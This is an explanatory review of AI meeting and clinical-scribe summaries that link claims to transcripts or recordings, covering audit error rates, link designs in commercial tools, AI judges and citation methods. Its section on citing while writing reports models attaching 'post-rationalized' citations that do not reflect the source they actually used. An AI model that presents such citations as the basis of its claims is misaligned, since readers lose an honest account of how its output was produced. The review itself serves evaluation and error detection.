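# Linking AI summaries of conversations to the transcript or recording: the evidence on trust and error detection

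## How a conversation becomes a summary with links to its source

An AI summary of a conversation is a short written account that software produces from recorded or live speech. Google Meet, Microsoft Teams and Zoom offer such summaries of video meetings to people who attended and people who did not. In medicine and social work, AI scribes draft the written record from the conversation, and the professional then reviews it. The summaries contain mistakes, so many tools attach source links. A source link leads from a passage of the summary to the part of the transcript, recording or document that is supposed to support it, so readers can check a doubtful sentence without replaying the whole conversation. Toolmakers also call these links "citations" or "evidence". Few experiments have used linked meeting summaries to test directly whether readers follow the links, whether following them exposes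 mistakes, or how the links affect readers' confidence.

The following invented example will recur. At 00:12:04 in a meeting, Priya says "I could get the draft to legal by Friday, if Tom's numbers are in". At 00:12:11 Tom says his numbers won't be ready before Monday. At 00:12:15 Priya says "Then let's say Wednesday". The AI summary reads "Priya will send the draft to legal by Friday (00:12:04)".

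That sentence is a claim, meaning a single statement that a reader can check on its own. It is an unsupported claim because the source contradicts it. The term also covers statements that the source does not contain, and many writers call both kinds hallucinations. The link still leads to a relevant line, which mentions Priya, the draft, legal and Friday. A careful reader might notice "could" and "if" in that line, but only the next two lines show that the condition failed and the date moved.

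### From sound to summary

*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026), a review of how AI scribes work, describes a chain in which each step receives only the output of the step before. Meeting tools follow much the same chain. Later steps cannot recover information that an earlier step drops, and they may produce fluent text that hides the omission.

A microphone first turns sound into an electrical signal, which the device measures thousands of times a second, storing the measurements as numbers. Anything that nobody said aloud is already missing at this stage, such as a gesture, a finding that the doctor saw but did not mention, or a judgement that someone kept to themselves. If Tom had answered Priya by shaking his head, an audio-only tool would have missed his answer. Overlapping voices and background noise degrade what the microphone does pick up.

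Speech recognition software, which turns recorded speech into a written transcript, then looks for words that fit the sound. Often more than one sequence of words fits, especially where people speak fast, interrupt each other or use specialist terms, and the software picks a probable one. An error in even a small word can change the meaning, as Priya's line would be close to a promise without its "if".

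The software also has to work out who spoke. It groups stretches of speech that seem to come from one voice and attaches a name or role to each group. Assigning a statement, decision or task to the wrong speaker is called misattribution. Kuhn gives the example of a clinician's question that appears in the note as the patient's statement, which changes the meaning even though every word is correct. Identifying speakers is easier in video meetings when each person joins under a separate name, and harder when several people share a room. Boston University warns users of Zoom's AI Companion that task assignment may not work as expected when people share a room. Granola, a meeting note-taker that runs on the user's own device, can label speakers by their display names in the main video services. Where that option is off or unavailable, its desktop transcript shows only "Me" and "Them", and the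 AI infers from context who "Them" was.

Next, a language model writes the summary piece by piece. Each piece is a likely continuation of the text so far, given the transcript and instructions about format. The model usually has no access to the audio. Microsoft lists the meeting transcript as the only source for the AI notes and tasks in Teams, so a speaker's doubtful tone doesn't affect them unless the words also express doubt. Kuhn's list of possible errors at this step includes denied symptoms reported as present, overstated certainty, and familiar clinical patterns that the model completes without evidence. The Friday claim overstates certainty and also misses a revision.

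*Summaries, Highlights, and Action Items* (Asthana, Hilleli and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that shows how such a sentence can come about. One model went through the transcript utterance by utterance and flagged key points and tasks, using about ten utterances of surrounding talk as input. A second model then rewrote each flagged utterance in the third person. In the paper's illustration, Serena's "I will finish this by Friday" becomes "Serena will finish the slides by Friday". This helps readers who were absent and wouldn't know what "this" meant, but the model has to fill in "the slides" from the neighbouring talk. A system built to turn remarks into free-standing tasks could also record a conditional remark as a task, even though two later remarks cancelled it. The prototype's second view produced one note for every eight utterances, so a boundary after Priya's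 first line could put her offer in one note and the new date in another. Current tools use much larger models that can take in far more of a meeting at once, which should make the boundary problem rarer but doesn't guarantee that the model will give the later line enough weight.

The last step is adding the source links. Some systems generate each link together with its sentence, and others search for a matching passage afterwards; these methods and their failure rates need a separate section. A link marks a starting point in the transcript or recording, and sometimes an end point, but the truth of a claim may depend on several passages far apart. Links also start from sentences in the summary, so they can't lead readers to important information that the summary omits, as would have happened if the tool had left out the legal deadline.

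### Kinds of link

Meeting tools most commonly link a summary to its source with timestamps. In February 2025, Google added them to the automatic notes in Google Meet. Google's example is "Sophie discussed the updated marketing plan (00:08:32)" (Google, 2025). Clicking the timestamp opens the transcript tab of the same document at that moment. For the Friday claim, a timestamp would take the reader to Priya's first line, with the rest of the meeting below it. Tom's answer would probably be on the screen, but the reader would still have to read past Priya's line, which already seems to confirm the claim.

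Other tools highlight a passage. In the AI scribe Abridge, the clinician selects any words in the note and the software highlights the matching passage in a transcript panel, according to Abridge's *Verify a Note With Linked Evidence*. The clinician can check a single phrase, such as a dose, without searching a long passage for the part that deals with it, but must first decide which words to check.

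A third design shows the source as a quoted passage. Hyprnote's *What is Source Analysis?* describes how a user of the meeting tool hovers over a line of the notes and clicks "Source" to open a small box with the exact transcript quote and an explanation of why the AI found it relevant. Teams has had a version of this on phones since 2024, when Microsoft's *New citations for Copilot in Teams responses in meetings and calls* announced citation numbers that open the quote behind an answer, with its speaker and time. This design is the quickest to check but the worst for the Friday claim, because a box that holds only the line from 00:12:04 leaves out the two lines the reader needs, and an explanation of the quote's relevance would add a reason to believe the mistake.

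A show-context feature addresses this by displaying the source passage together with what people said before and after it. In the prototype from Asthana and colleagues, the "show context" command reveals up to three utterances on either side of the detected note or task. That is enough for Priya because Tom's answer and the new date come immediately after the source passage. It would not be enough if the two of them had returned to the deadline at minute forty.

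Finally, a link can jump to the audio or video. Abridge plays the original sound when the clinician double-clicks the highlighted passage. In Teams, each topic in the AI summary has a timestamp that jumps to that spot in the recording, according to *New Microsoft Teams Meeting Recap Features with Copilot*, a guide from Chris Menard Training, an independent software trainer. Only links to the recording let the reader check the transcript as well as the summary, because every other kind leads to text produced by speech recognition. But listening is slower than reading, since a reader can glance at three lines of text in the time it takes to hear one.

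### What the tools offered in late 2026

Most of these designs were on the market by the end of 2026. The makers' pages show that the conditions attached to the designs matter as much as the designs themselves.

Google Meet's notes include citations only if the meeting's host has both transcription and note-taking on. Google gave this condition on its help page in February 2026 and placed the citations throughout the "details" section of the notes. In April, Google described that section as one of four, alongside the summary, decisions and next steps, but did not mention citations in that description. If the citations are still only in the details section, a deadline listed under "next steps" has no timestamp beside it, and the reader has to find the same point further down, in the details. Google also emails the organiser the summary and next steps with a link to the full notes, so the organiser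 can read the deadline without opening the document that contains the citations.

Teams offers the most ways to find a moment in a meeting. Besides the topic timestamps, Microsoft describes markers on the recording for each speaker and for each mention of the user's name. Organisers can also email the AI summary to participants outside the organisation, who have no access to the recap page and so, it seems, cannot check the summary. Microsoft plans to add links to the exact supporting passage, first for Word and PowerPoint files and later for meetings, with general release due in February 2027 (*Deep citations in Copilot*, product roadmap entry, 2025).

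Microsoft now offers meeting summaries with no saved transcript or recording behind them. Microsoft's *Intelligent meeting recap available without saving transcript* (2026) records the launch of this option in October 2026. According to Microsoft's *AI meeting recap without transcript to meet compliance policies* (2026), the option exists because some organisations limit or prohibit keeping transcripts and recordings. The summary is then the only written account the tool keeps, so anyone who doubts a claim in it has to ask someone who was at the meeting. A preview feature called "meeting memory" stores an AI-written digest, which the Copilot assistant can use to answer questions even after someone has deleted the transcript. The digest contains no transcript excerpts, and the citations in Copilot's answers link to the meeting invitation or the recap page rather than to the words anyone spoke.

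Granola's *AI-enhanced notes* explains that a magnifying glass beside each note shows where the note came from, either in the transcript or in the user's own typed notes. Links to typed notes call for some caution, because a user who misheard Priya and typed "Friday" could be shown that same word as the source. Granola saves no audio or video, so nobody can check the transcript against the sound. Its *Recall exactly what was said and when, across every meeting* presents this as giving up playback in exchange for a privacy guarantee.

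Among AI scribes, Abridge's highlight-and-listen design goes furthest in linking the note to its source. Microsoft's Dragon Copilot shows physicians the note and transcript side by side, except in the mobile app, but they have to find the relevant passage by reading. A blue background marks the sections that the AI wrote. According to Microsoft's *The review workflow*, the colour disappears once the user makes edits.

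Nurses who use Dragon Copilot get something closer to a source link. When the AI fills in a value on a flowsheet, the chart of a patient's measurements and assessments, the nurse can select it and see the words it was based on. Microsoft removes this display once the nurse files the flowsheet. After that, only the nurse who made the recording can open the transcript, according to Microsoft's *Dragon Copilot FAQs (nurse managers)*, and Microsoft keeps audio and transcripts for at most 90 days. These limits protect patients' privacy, but they also prevent a colleague on the next shift from checking the value against the transcript before acting on it, even though that colleague needs the check more than the nurse who was in the room. In its training guide *Model and coach review of AI-generated output*, Microsoft asks experienced staff to present review to colleagues as "a quick step, not extra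 work".

### Trust, reliance and two ways of being wrong

Makers often present source links as a reason to trust the product. Microsoft describes deep citations as "boosting trust" in its roadmap entry, and Abridge writes that its links help clinicians "quickly trust and verify the output". Trusting a summary is different from verifying it, and researchers have to distinguish between the two.

Trust is a reader's belief that the AI is accurate, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is whether the reader accepts or rejects the AI's output. The two can differ. For example, a manager may say in a survey that AI notes are unreliable, then forward them unread because the next meeting has started. Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, as the legal team would if it kept Friday afternoon free for Priya's draft.

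Two further measures describe how well a reader tells right claims from wrong ones. The error detection rate is the share of wrong claims that the reader identifies as wrong. A false alarm is a correct claim that the reader rejects as wrong. Suppose a summary contains twenty claims, two of them wrong. A reader who rejects one wrong claim and one correct claim has an error detection rate of 50% and one false alarm among eighteen correct claims. A reader who rejects all twenty has a detection rate of 100% but eighteen false alarms. An experiment that reports only the detection rate can't distinguish this reader from one who rejects only the two wrong claims.

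This is why a rise in trust is good only when the summary is accurate. If all twenty claims are right, a suspicious reader wastes time checking them, and reassuring links save some of that time. But the same reassurance does harm if one of the claims is the incorrect one about Friday. A colleague who half-remembers the word "Wednesday" might have asked Priya about an unlinked sentence. With a link, the timestamp or a quick look at the line behind it may be enough to convince them that Friday is right. Useful links would make readers believe the correct claims more and the wrong ones less, and a questionnaire about the tool as a whole cannot show whether that has happened.

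## What audits find wrong in AI summaries of conversations

The more often AI summaries are wrong, the more harm a reassuring link to the source can do. The most detailed recent count of errors comes from *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), which tested three commercial AI scribes on the same 142 medical consultations. It verified at least one failure in 177 of the 565 resulting notes (31.3%).

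### How the census of AI scribes worked

None of the 142 consultations involved real patients. Fifty-seven were recordings of British primary care clinicians with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American outpatient visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40. Two of the three AI scribes were given replayed audio. The third was given the transcript and produced each note in two formats, so half of the notes came from it.

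An AI model, Claude Opus 5, then compared every note with its transcript twelve times. In each of eleven passes it looked for a single kind of mistake, such as a wrong dose or a confusion of left and right, and in the twelfth it looked for anything else. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then each checked these against the full note and transcript, and were told to reject an error if they could defend doing so. An error counted if both models upheld it, or if they disagreed and a third model upheld it, which left 618. The same mistake was often caught in several passes, and the researchers estimate that the 618 amount to about 265 distinct errors.

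Two clinicians checked samples of the result. A physician among the authors upheld 20 of 21 surviving findings, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. But the clinicians also accepted all thirteen suspected errors that the models had rejected and the researchers had mixed in, which makes their agreement less reassuring. The models may have rejected real errors, or clinicians may tend to agree when shown a suspected error, and the samples don't show which.

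The set-up also affects the rate. None of the scribes had a patient record to draw on, and they sometimes made up a patient's name when it was inaudible or a patient's sex when nobody mentioned it. One note called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Without the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with a failure falls to 24.8%. The census also has no human-written notes for comparison. Fox and colleagues cite a study by a scribe's maker that reported hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' own notes for the same visits, so an audit would probably find some errors in physicians' notes too. The census authors build evaluation tools commercially, so they have an interest in concluding that notes need evaluating, although they have published their prompts and all 618 findings.

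### Why the audits disagree

The census also tested how much its error counts depended on the instructions given to the reviewing model. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5 115 of the notes again, with 1,295 possible errors and the same evidence, but a more lenient instruction. Instead of rejecting every possible error it defensibly could, the model now had to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. The share of possible errors it upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Under the lenient instruction, 96.5% of these notes had at least one upheld error, compared with 27.8% under the census's own procedure. The choice of model also mattered: GPT-5.5, working alone under the strict instruction, flagged 54.8% of the notes.

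The "one note in three" figure therefore depends on how strict the reviewer was as well as on the scribes' errors, and there is no independent answer key for deciding which standard is right. Strict review is more likely to uphold errors that a reviewer can check directly. The models upheld 32.2% of the suspected errors in doses and measurements, but only 4.5% of those in which a note presented a plan or possibility as done or definite. The summary of Priya's meeting made the same kind of change when it turned her "could" into "will". A strict reviewer might not have counted that as an error, but would presumably have counted the wrong day.

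This preference also helps explain why audits disagree most about omissions. Omissions made up 23.1% of the census's findings. Fox and colleagues compare this with three earlier audits by human reviewers. Biro and colleagues (2025) found that omissions were 83% of one product's errors and 54% of another's. Anderson and colleagues (2025) found a share of 76.3% across five products, and Kernberg and colleagues (2024), who used ChatGPT-4 rather than a commercial scribe, found 86.3%.

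The census flagged more suspected omissions than any other type of mistake, but its models confirmed only 6.1% of them, compared with 24.6% of suspected fabrications. A reviewer can check for a fabrication by searching the transcript, but people can reasonably disagree about what a note should have mentioned. The models also counted a fact as recorded if it appeared anywhere in the note, even in a section where nobody would look for it, which accounted for ten of the 40 rejected omissions that the researchers re-examined. Some of the disagreement is still real, since Biro's two products differed by 29 points under the same reviewers and method.

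Audits report more similar rates when they count the same kind of error. The census found at least one omission in 15.4% of notes, and physicians in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reported one in 18%. These physicians, at the University of California, Davis, rated 356 AI drafts of their own notes. They also reported hallucinations in 11.5% and "accidental inclusions" in 9.3%, meaning real remarks that the AI wrongly included or misattributed. In 19 of the notes (5.3%), they saw an error that carried a serious risk of harm if left uncorrected. They typically rated a note about four hours after the visit and couldn't report the omission of a detail they had forgotten, so the true share of notes with omissions was probably higher.

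Two other sources offer weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026), Kahl, Frieden and colleagues found that physicians who tried a chart-summarising tool complained of missing information 46 times and of hallucinations five times. That tool summarised written records, not conversations, and ran on a 2023 model that could read only a few notes at once. Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that Ontario's auditor general found incorrect, incomplete and invented information in the output of AI scribes that the government recommended. The auditor's evidence included tests with two simulated consultations.

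Rates per sentence sound far lower than any of these. Asgari and colleagues (2025), whose work Fox and colleagues describe as vendor-affiliated, had 50 doctors annotate 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. The doctors found that 1.47% of the note sentences were unsupported and 3.45% of the transcript sentences were wrongly omitted. Kahl and colleagues report that the material came from 450 notes, or about 29 sentences per note. If unsupported sentences fell at random, about 35% of notes would contain at least one (1 − 0.9853²⁹). They probably cluster in the worst notes, which would lower that figure, but a rate of 1.47% per sentence can be compatible with a rate of about a third per note. The 3.45% is a share of transcript sentences, many of which are greetings and repetitions that belong in no note, so comparing the two percentages doesn't show how much more common omissions are than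 unsupported claims.

### Errors in dialogue and in business meetings

A medical note has a fairly fixed format and usually draws on two speakers. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) looked more generally at what goes wrong when a summary turns several people's remarks into one third-person account. Annotators found at least one hallucination in 70.3% of 192 summaries. Its list of errors includes misattribution, remarks in the wrong order, and changed meaning, such as a question reported as a statement. Another error, "viewpoint distortion", affected 20.8% of the summaries and occurs when a summary states as fact something that a speaker merely said. A summary of Priya's meeting would do this if it read "The numbers will not be ready before Monday" and left out that this was Tom's estimate. 29.7% of the summaries skipped at least one whole turn of the conversation, most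 often one from the middle.

These were short written chats between a person and an AI assistant, and the summaries came from Llama 3.3, which newer models have long surpassed. Current tools should do better on such material. But every turn in the chats had a correct speaker label and nobody interrupted, so software has more chances to confuse the speakers in a spoken meeting.

Counts comparable to the scribe census are hard to find for business meetings. The nearest substitute is *OSynth* (Porada, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026), a study from Otter.ai, which sells a meeting note-taker. The researchers generated 570 hours of artificial meetings in 160 invented organisations, so they knew who had agreed to do what. Given only the audio of a single meeting, a system built on OpenAI's models assigned 48.5% of tasks to the right person, and one built on Google's Gemini models assigned 6.9%. With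 emails, slides and samples of each speaker's voice, the figures rose to 69.0% and 63.0%. The Gemini system probably scored so low on audio alone because it relied on voice samples to identify speakers. A video service that can match each voice to an account has an advantage over either system working from audio alone.

In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Microsoft researchers Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) tested how AI assistants answer questions about a meeting, a task close to summarising it. They used 20 transcripts of design, academic and parliamentary meetings, and software that learned which sorts of question caused trouble and then asked more of them. GPT-5.2 failed on 5.2% of the questions and the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini on 15.3%. Everyday failure rates should be lower, since the software sought out difficult questions. Overconfident paraphrase, unjustified quantities and misattribution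 accounted for more than 60% of the failures, so when the assistants failed, they had usually found the right part of the meeting but misreported it. The Friday claim would count as overconfident paraphrase.

Older collections of faulty meeting summaries can't show how often AI summaries contain errors. *What's Wrong?* (2024) describes 200 summaries, 169 of them with annotated errors, but it added the 31 error-free ones as controls and used some weaker models to obtain severe mistakes.

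### What a source link can reveal

*Is my Meeting Summary Good?* (2024) distinguishes total omissions, in which a topic is absent from the summary, from partial omissions, in which the summary mentions the topic without its details. In a partial omission, the sentence that mentions the topic can link to the passage containing the missing details, but a total omission has no sentence to link from.

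The table below applies the same reasoning to the other errors. None of these audits tested links, so the last column is inferred from what a link displays. The spouse's medication example comes from Taylor and colleagues, and the other examples come from the scribe census.

| Error | Example | What a source link can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Invented detail | The patient's name is inaudible and the note supplies "Gemzar" | No passage supports the name, so a missing or irrelevant link is a warning |
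| Wrong detail | The clinician allows up to two 500mg tablets four times a day; the note halves the dose | The error, if the reader compares the numbers |
| Misheard word | Cetraben, a skin cream, becomes cetirizine, an antihistamine | If speech recognition caused the error, the transcript repeats it and only the recording exposes it |
| Misattribution | The note lists a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's | The error, if the passage makes clear whose medication it is |
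| Overstated certainty | A heart tracing that the clinic has yet to arrange becomes one done today | The error, if the reader compares the wording closely |
| Retracted statement | The clinician proposes a thumb splint and at once changes it to a wrist brace; the note records the splint as applied | Apparent support for the splint, unless the link also displays the correction |
| Partial omission | The note gives the advice for gastroenteritis but not the diagnosis | The diagnosis, if the clinician mentioned it close to the linked advice |
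| Total omission | The patient answers a question about allergies and the note says nothing about them | Nothing |

One case from the census doesn't clearly belong in any row. During a telephone consultation, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The scribe's note still included a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. Across ten consultations, notes from two of the three scribes contained errors of this type.

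Suppose the scribe had attached a source link to that section. The link would probably lead to the passage where the patient described the rash. A hurried reader would see a rash in both the note and the transcript, perhaps in identical words. The mistake is in the heading, because a description under "physical examination" means that the clinician observed it. To catch this, the reader has to notice that the patient is speaking. The clinician's remark about being unable to examine anyone would confirm the error, but the reader would see it only if the link displayed enough of the surrounding conversation.

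The clinician who made the call knows that no examination took place. A colleague reading the note months later would need the link to the transcript to find that out, but the transcript may be gone by then, as with Dragon Copilot.

Suppose the clinician had also told the patient to come in if the rash spread, and the scribe had left this out. Every link in the note could still be correct. A reader who opened them all would then find each sentence supported and might conclude that the note was sound, because nothing would show that the warning was missing. Fixed headings help somewhat, since an empty "Allergies" field is easier to notice than a missing paragraph. A free-form meeting summary gives a reader who wasn't there little sign that anything is missing.

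### Using AI to look for omissions

A second AI model could read the transcript and the summary and report what is missing. Developers already use such models, called judges, to check the output of scribes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the census, tested how well judges do this. The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each a sound note and a copy with one flaw. They removed a fact from the copy in 298 pairs and added or altered something in the other 202.

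Eight judge designs compared a flawed copy of a note with a sound one. They ranked the flawed copy lower in 79 to 94% of pairs when the flaw was added or altered content, but in only 50 to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. These figures overstate how well the judges would do in a real clinic, where there is no sound copy to compare with. On single notes, the best design with a tolerable false-alarm rate flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Rewording the prompt or asking the judge eight times made little practical difference.

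Fox and colleagues explain that a judge can quote a wrong sentence as evidence, but an omission leaves no text to quote. This also applies to source links. Their remedy is to start from the transcript. One model lists the facts that the conversation established, without seeing the note, and a judge then checks whether each fact is in the note. If any critical fact is absent, the system flags the note and names the fact. This caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A cheaper version put the whole procedure into a single prompt and let the model reason. It caught 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%, but returned only a score, so a reader would know that something was probably missing but not what it was.

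The researchers got only about a third of the improvement when they gave a judge the list but still asked for one overall score. The rest came from asking for a separate answer about each fact. The benefit therefore seems to come from replacing a vague question about completeness with many questions that have definite answers. CARE, a system by Bedi and colleagues (2026), likewise treats hallucinations and omissions as separate detection problems.

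The remedy has limits. When a note left a fact out of its proper place but still included it under another heading, the fact-by-fact system caught none of 57 cases and the single prompt caught four. On real notes from the census, the single prompt flagged 85.1% of those with a verified omission, but also 44.2% of those with no verified failure. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the census's strict reviewers had rejected. After the researchers reset the threshold for real notes, the prompt flagged 32.2% of the first group and 5.2% of the second.

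Readers also cannot rely on an AI judge to find every error other than omissions. Ramnath and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find specific errors in dialogue summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on summaries with and without the error, so guessing scores about 50%. The two models scored 71% and 73% for misattribution, but only 55% and 52% for changed meaning. Newer models may do better, but these results suggest that an AI judge may well miss errors such as a change from "could" to "will", which a reader with the right passage on the screen has some chance of catching.

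Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, use the transcript to check and repair the note. Their software lists the medical concepts in the conversation and finds those with no match in the draft. A model then adds a short sentence for each missing concept, guided by up to two passages that mention it. In tests on rehabilitation sessions and simulated medical visits, the share of the clinician's own documented content that appeared in the AI note rose by up to seven percentage points. The model cited the supporting passage for every addition. The researchers removed these citations before scoring the notes, but a scribe could keep them as source links so that readers could check each added fact against the conversation, though the note would be longer.

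## How links are made and how often they are wrong

A source link can be wrong even when the summary is right, and the likely errors depend on how the tool made the link. A language model can cite passages as it writes the summary. The tool can also match the finished summary to the transcript in a second step, or select passages first and write the summary from them.

### Citing while writing

To get links from the model as it writes, software labels each turn of the transcript with a number or a time and tells the model to end every sentence with the label of the turn that supports it. For Priya's meeting, the model would write "Priya will send the draft to legal by Friday" followed by "00:12:04", which the software turns into a link. Some systems also ask for a quotation. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models copy a short quote after each claim so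 that software could check whether the quote appeared in the source.

The model generates the label in the same way as the rest of the sentence, so the label doesn't record which passage led to the claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a question about the capital of Germany. A model may answer "Berlin" from its training and then cite a document that agrees. The citation is correct because the document supports the answer, but the paper calls it "post-rationalized" because the answer didn't come from the document. Priya's deadline wouldn't be in the model's training data, but the model can still complete a familiar pattern, such as a task due on Friday, and then cite a line that mentions Friday.

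Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTrace*, tested whether models use the passages they cite. They asked Qwen2.5-Omni, a small model that accepts sound and video, to answer questions about audio clips and cite a time span after each sentence. Of the 120 answers that contained a time span, 32 repeated the example span from the instructions. The researchers also silenced parts of each clip and measured how much less probable the model's own answer became. They compared silencing the cited seconds with silencing the same number of seconds that had received the most attention, meaning the weight a model gives to each part of its input as it writes. Silencing the high-attention seconds had 3.1 times the effect. With the newer Qwen3-Omni, the ratio was about 1.2.

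Links based on attention would therefore come closer to showing what the model used, but they require access to the model's internals, which toolmakers who rent a model from another company don't have. Training models to give correct answers doesn't seem to reduce post-rationalisation. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) tested three models trained this way, and the models they started from, on four datasets. Eleven of the twelve comparisons showed no clear change, and the other showed an increase.

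### Matching afterwards

In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) used a chain of GPT-4 prompts to link a summary to its source. The first prompt produced the summary, the second split the finished summary into small claims, and the third matched each claim to passages in the source. They call the links "synthetic" because the links don't necessarily reflect how the AI produced the summary.

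In *LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025), the search starts only when a reader highlights words in the text. A model rewrites the highlighted words so that they make sense alone, for instance by replacing "they" with "consumers", and then copies out the source passages that support the rewritten version. The reader can check one doubtful detail without reading the evidence for the whole sentence.

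Other systems match by calculation. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, describe one such system in detail. Clinicians who tried it on invented patient records found it easy to use. The software splits the source note into sentences, and a model called all-mpnet-base-v2 turns each one into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The software does the same for each sentence of the summary and compares a summary sentence *a* with every source sentence *b* by cosine similarity:

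cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖)

The software calculates *a* · *b* by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. ‖*a*‖ is the length of *a*, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If each embedding had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when the two lists point in the same direction.

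The system links each summary sentence to the source sentence with the highest similarity score. It classes the summary sentence as "verified" if the score is 0.70 or above and "unverified" if it is lower, although the reader can still click an unverified sentence. The developers chose 0.70 after clinicians reviewed the quality of the matches, and they describe it as a calibration, not a formally validated threshold. The summarising software records which note each summary sentence came from, but within that note the similarity score alone determines which sentence the reader sees.

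The invented scores below show how this method could work on Priya's meeting. The first column is for the wrong claim, "Priya will send the draft to legal by Friday", and the second is for the same claim with the right day.

| Transcript | "by Friday" (wrong) | "by Wednesday" (right) |
|---|---|---|
| 00:12:04, Priya: "I could get the draft to legal by Friday, if Tom's numbers are in" | 0.88 | 0.81 |
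| 00:12:11, Tom: his numbers won't be ready before Monday | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 00:12:15, Priya: "Then let's say Wednesday" | 0.31 | 0.52 |

Both claims link to 00:12:04 and count as "verified", because that line, like each claim, mentions Priya, the draft and the legal team. The line seems to confirm the wrong claim and contradict the right one, which could lead a careful reader to reject the right one. A stricter threshold of 0.85 would make matters worse, because the wrong claim would still be "verified" and the right one would not.

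Similarity scores measure whether two sentences are about the same thing, so sentences that disagree on an important detail can still score as similar. *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) notes that "30 killed" and "47 killed" have similar embeddings. Guan's system therefore uses a second model to check that each statement follows from the other before treating them as equivalent. Without that check, the share of matched pairs that were truly equivalent fell from 90% to 71%. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that leading language models can also mistake a shared topic for support when judging legal citations.

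Picking the highest score also means that every sentence gets a link, including sentences with no basis in the source. Batista, Vatai and Wahib (2025), in *Think Before You Attribute*, tried to fix this in a system later named SAFE. Before any matching, a classifier uses features such as a sentence's length and readability to predict whether it needs no source, one source or several. Matching each sentence to the closest quote was right for 54 to 71% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and adding the classifier raised this to between 54 and 76%. The largest gain, four to five percentage points, came on a dataset the researchers had cleaned by hand, and the gains on the other two were under two points. The system had at most a dozen quotes to choose from per answer, far fewer than the turns in a typical meeting. When the researchers ran it on ChatGPT's summary of a scientific paper, it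 linked invented sentences to seemingly random parts of the paper.

### Choosing the passages first

Guan's system selects evidence before writing the summary. A language model breaks each source document into small claims and copies a supporting quote for each one. Because models miscount positions, text-matching software locates each quote in the source and stores its position. The system discards any claim whose quote the software can't find, groups equivalent claims from different documents, and selects the important ones. A model then writes the summary from the selected claims, ending each sentence with the identifiers of the claims it uses, which link to the stored positions. Another model checks each sentence against its linked passages, and the system repairs or drops the sentences that fail.

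Of the three methods, this one comes closest to recording where a claim came from. The model writes only from claims with a known location, and each identifier leads to a fixed place in the source. But the model still chooses which identifiers to put after a sentence, so that part of the link is generated, as it is when a model cites while writing. Guan stresses that the stored location guarantees only that the link leads to a specific piece of source text, not that the text supports the sentence.

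Guan tested the effect of the order of the steps by building a version that used the same claims but added the citations after writing. An automatic judge rated 84% of the original system's citations as correct, compared with 79% of the other version's. The order had a larger effect on coverage. The version that cited afterwards left 11% of its sentences without any link, and its linked claims had an average of 1.3 passages each instead of 1.8. Selecting evidence first costs about eight times as much as having a model summarise and cite in one go. Guan tested the system only on English news articles, which are easier than meetings to break into self-contained claims.

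### Measuring citations

Researchers usually score links on citation recall and citation precision. Citation recall is the share of claims that their linked passages together fully support. Citation precision is the share of links that contribute to that support. For example, if a summary has ten claims and the linked passages fully support seven of them, citation recall is 70%. If nine of the summary's twelve links contribute to that support, citation precision is 75%.

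Researchers differ on when a link counts as contributing to a claim's support. In *MMLongCite* (2025), a link counts only if the claim is fully supported and would no longer be if that link were removed. If Priya confirmed Wednesday twice and the summary linked to both remarks, neither link would count, because either remark would support the claim on its own. People in meetings often repeat decisions, so this definition would penalise links that a reader might find useful.

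*Where Did the Evidence Go?* (2026), a paper on AI memory for long conversations, compares the turns a system cites with the turns marked as evidence in the test data. Suppose the evidence for the Wednesday deadline is all three turns in the table above, and a tool cites 00:12:04 and one unrelated turn. One of the two cited turns is evidence, so precision is 50%. The tool cited one of the three evidence turns, so recall is 33%. The paper also uses a looser measure, which counts an answer as "citation-grounded" if every citation is valid and at least one cited turn is evidence. The false Friday claim would pass this test, because 00:12:04 is one of the three evidence turns. The paper scores the correctness of answers separately, but a toolmaker that reported only the looser measure could make its links look much better than they are.

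### How accurate links are now

Kambhamettu and colleagues asked clinical informatics fellows to check 159 links between GPT-4's summaries and ten medical notes. The fellows judged 129 links (81%) completely correct and 12 (8%) incorrect. In the other 18 (11%), the summary slightly changed the meaning of the linked passage. For example, one summary had "sore throat and cough" where the note had "rhinopharyngitis", a condition that often but not always causes them. The notes were typically about 300 words long, so GPT-4 had far less text to search than in a transcript of an hour-long meeting.

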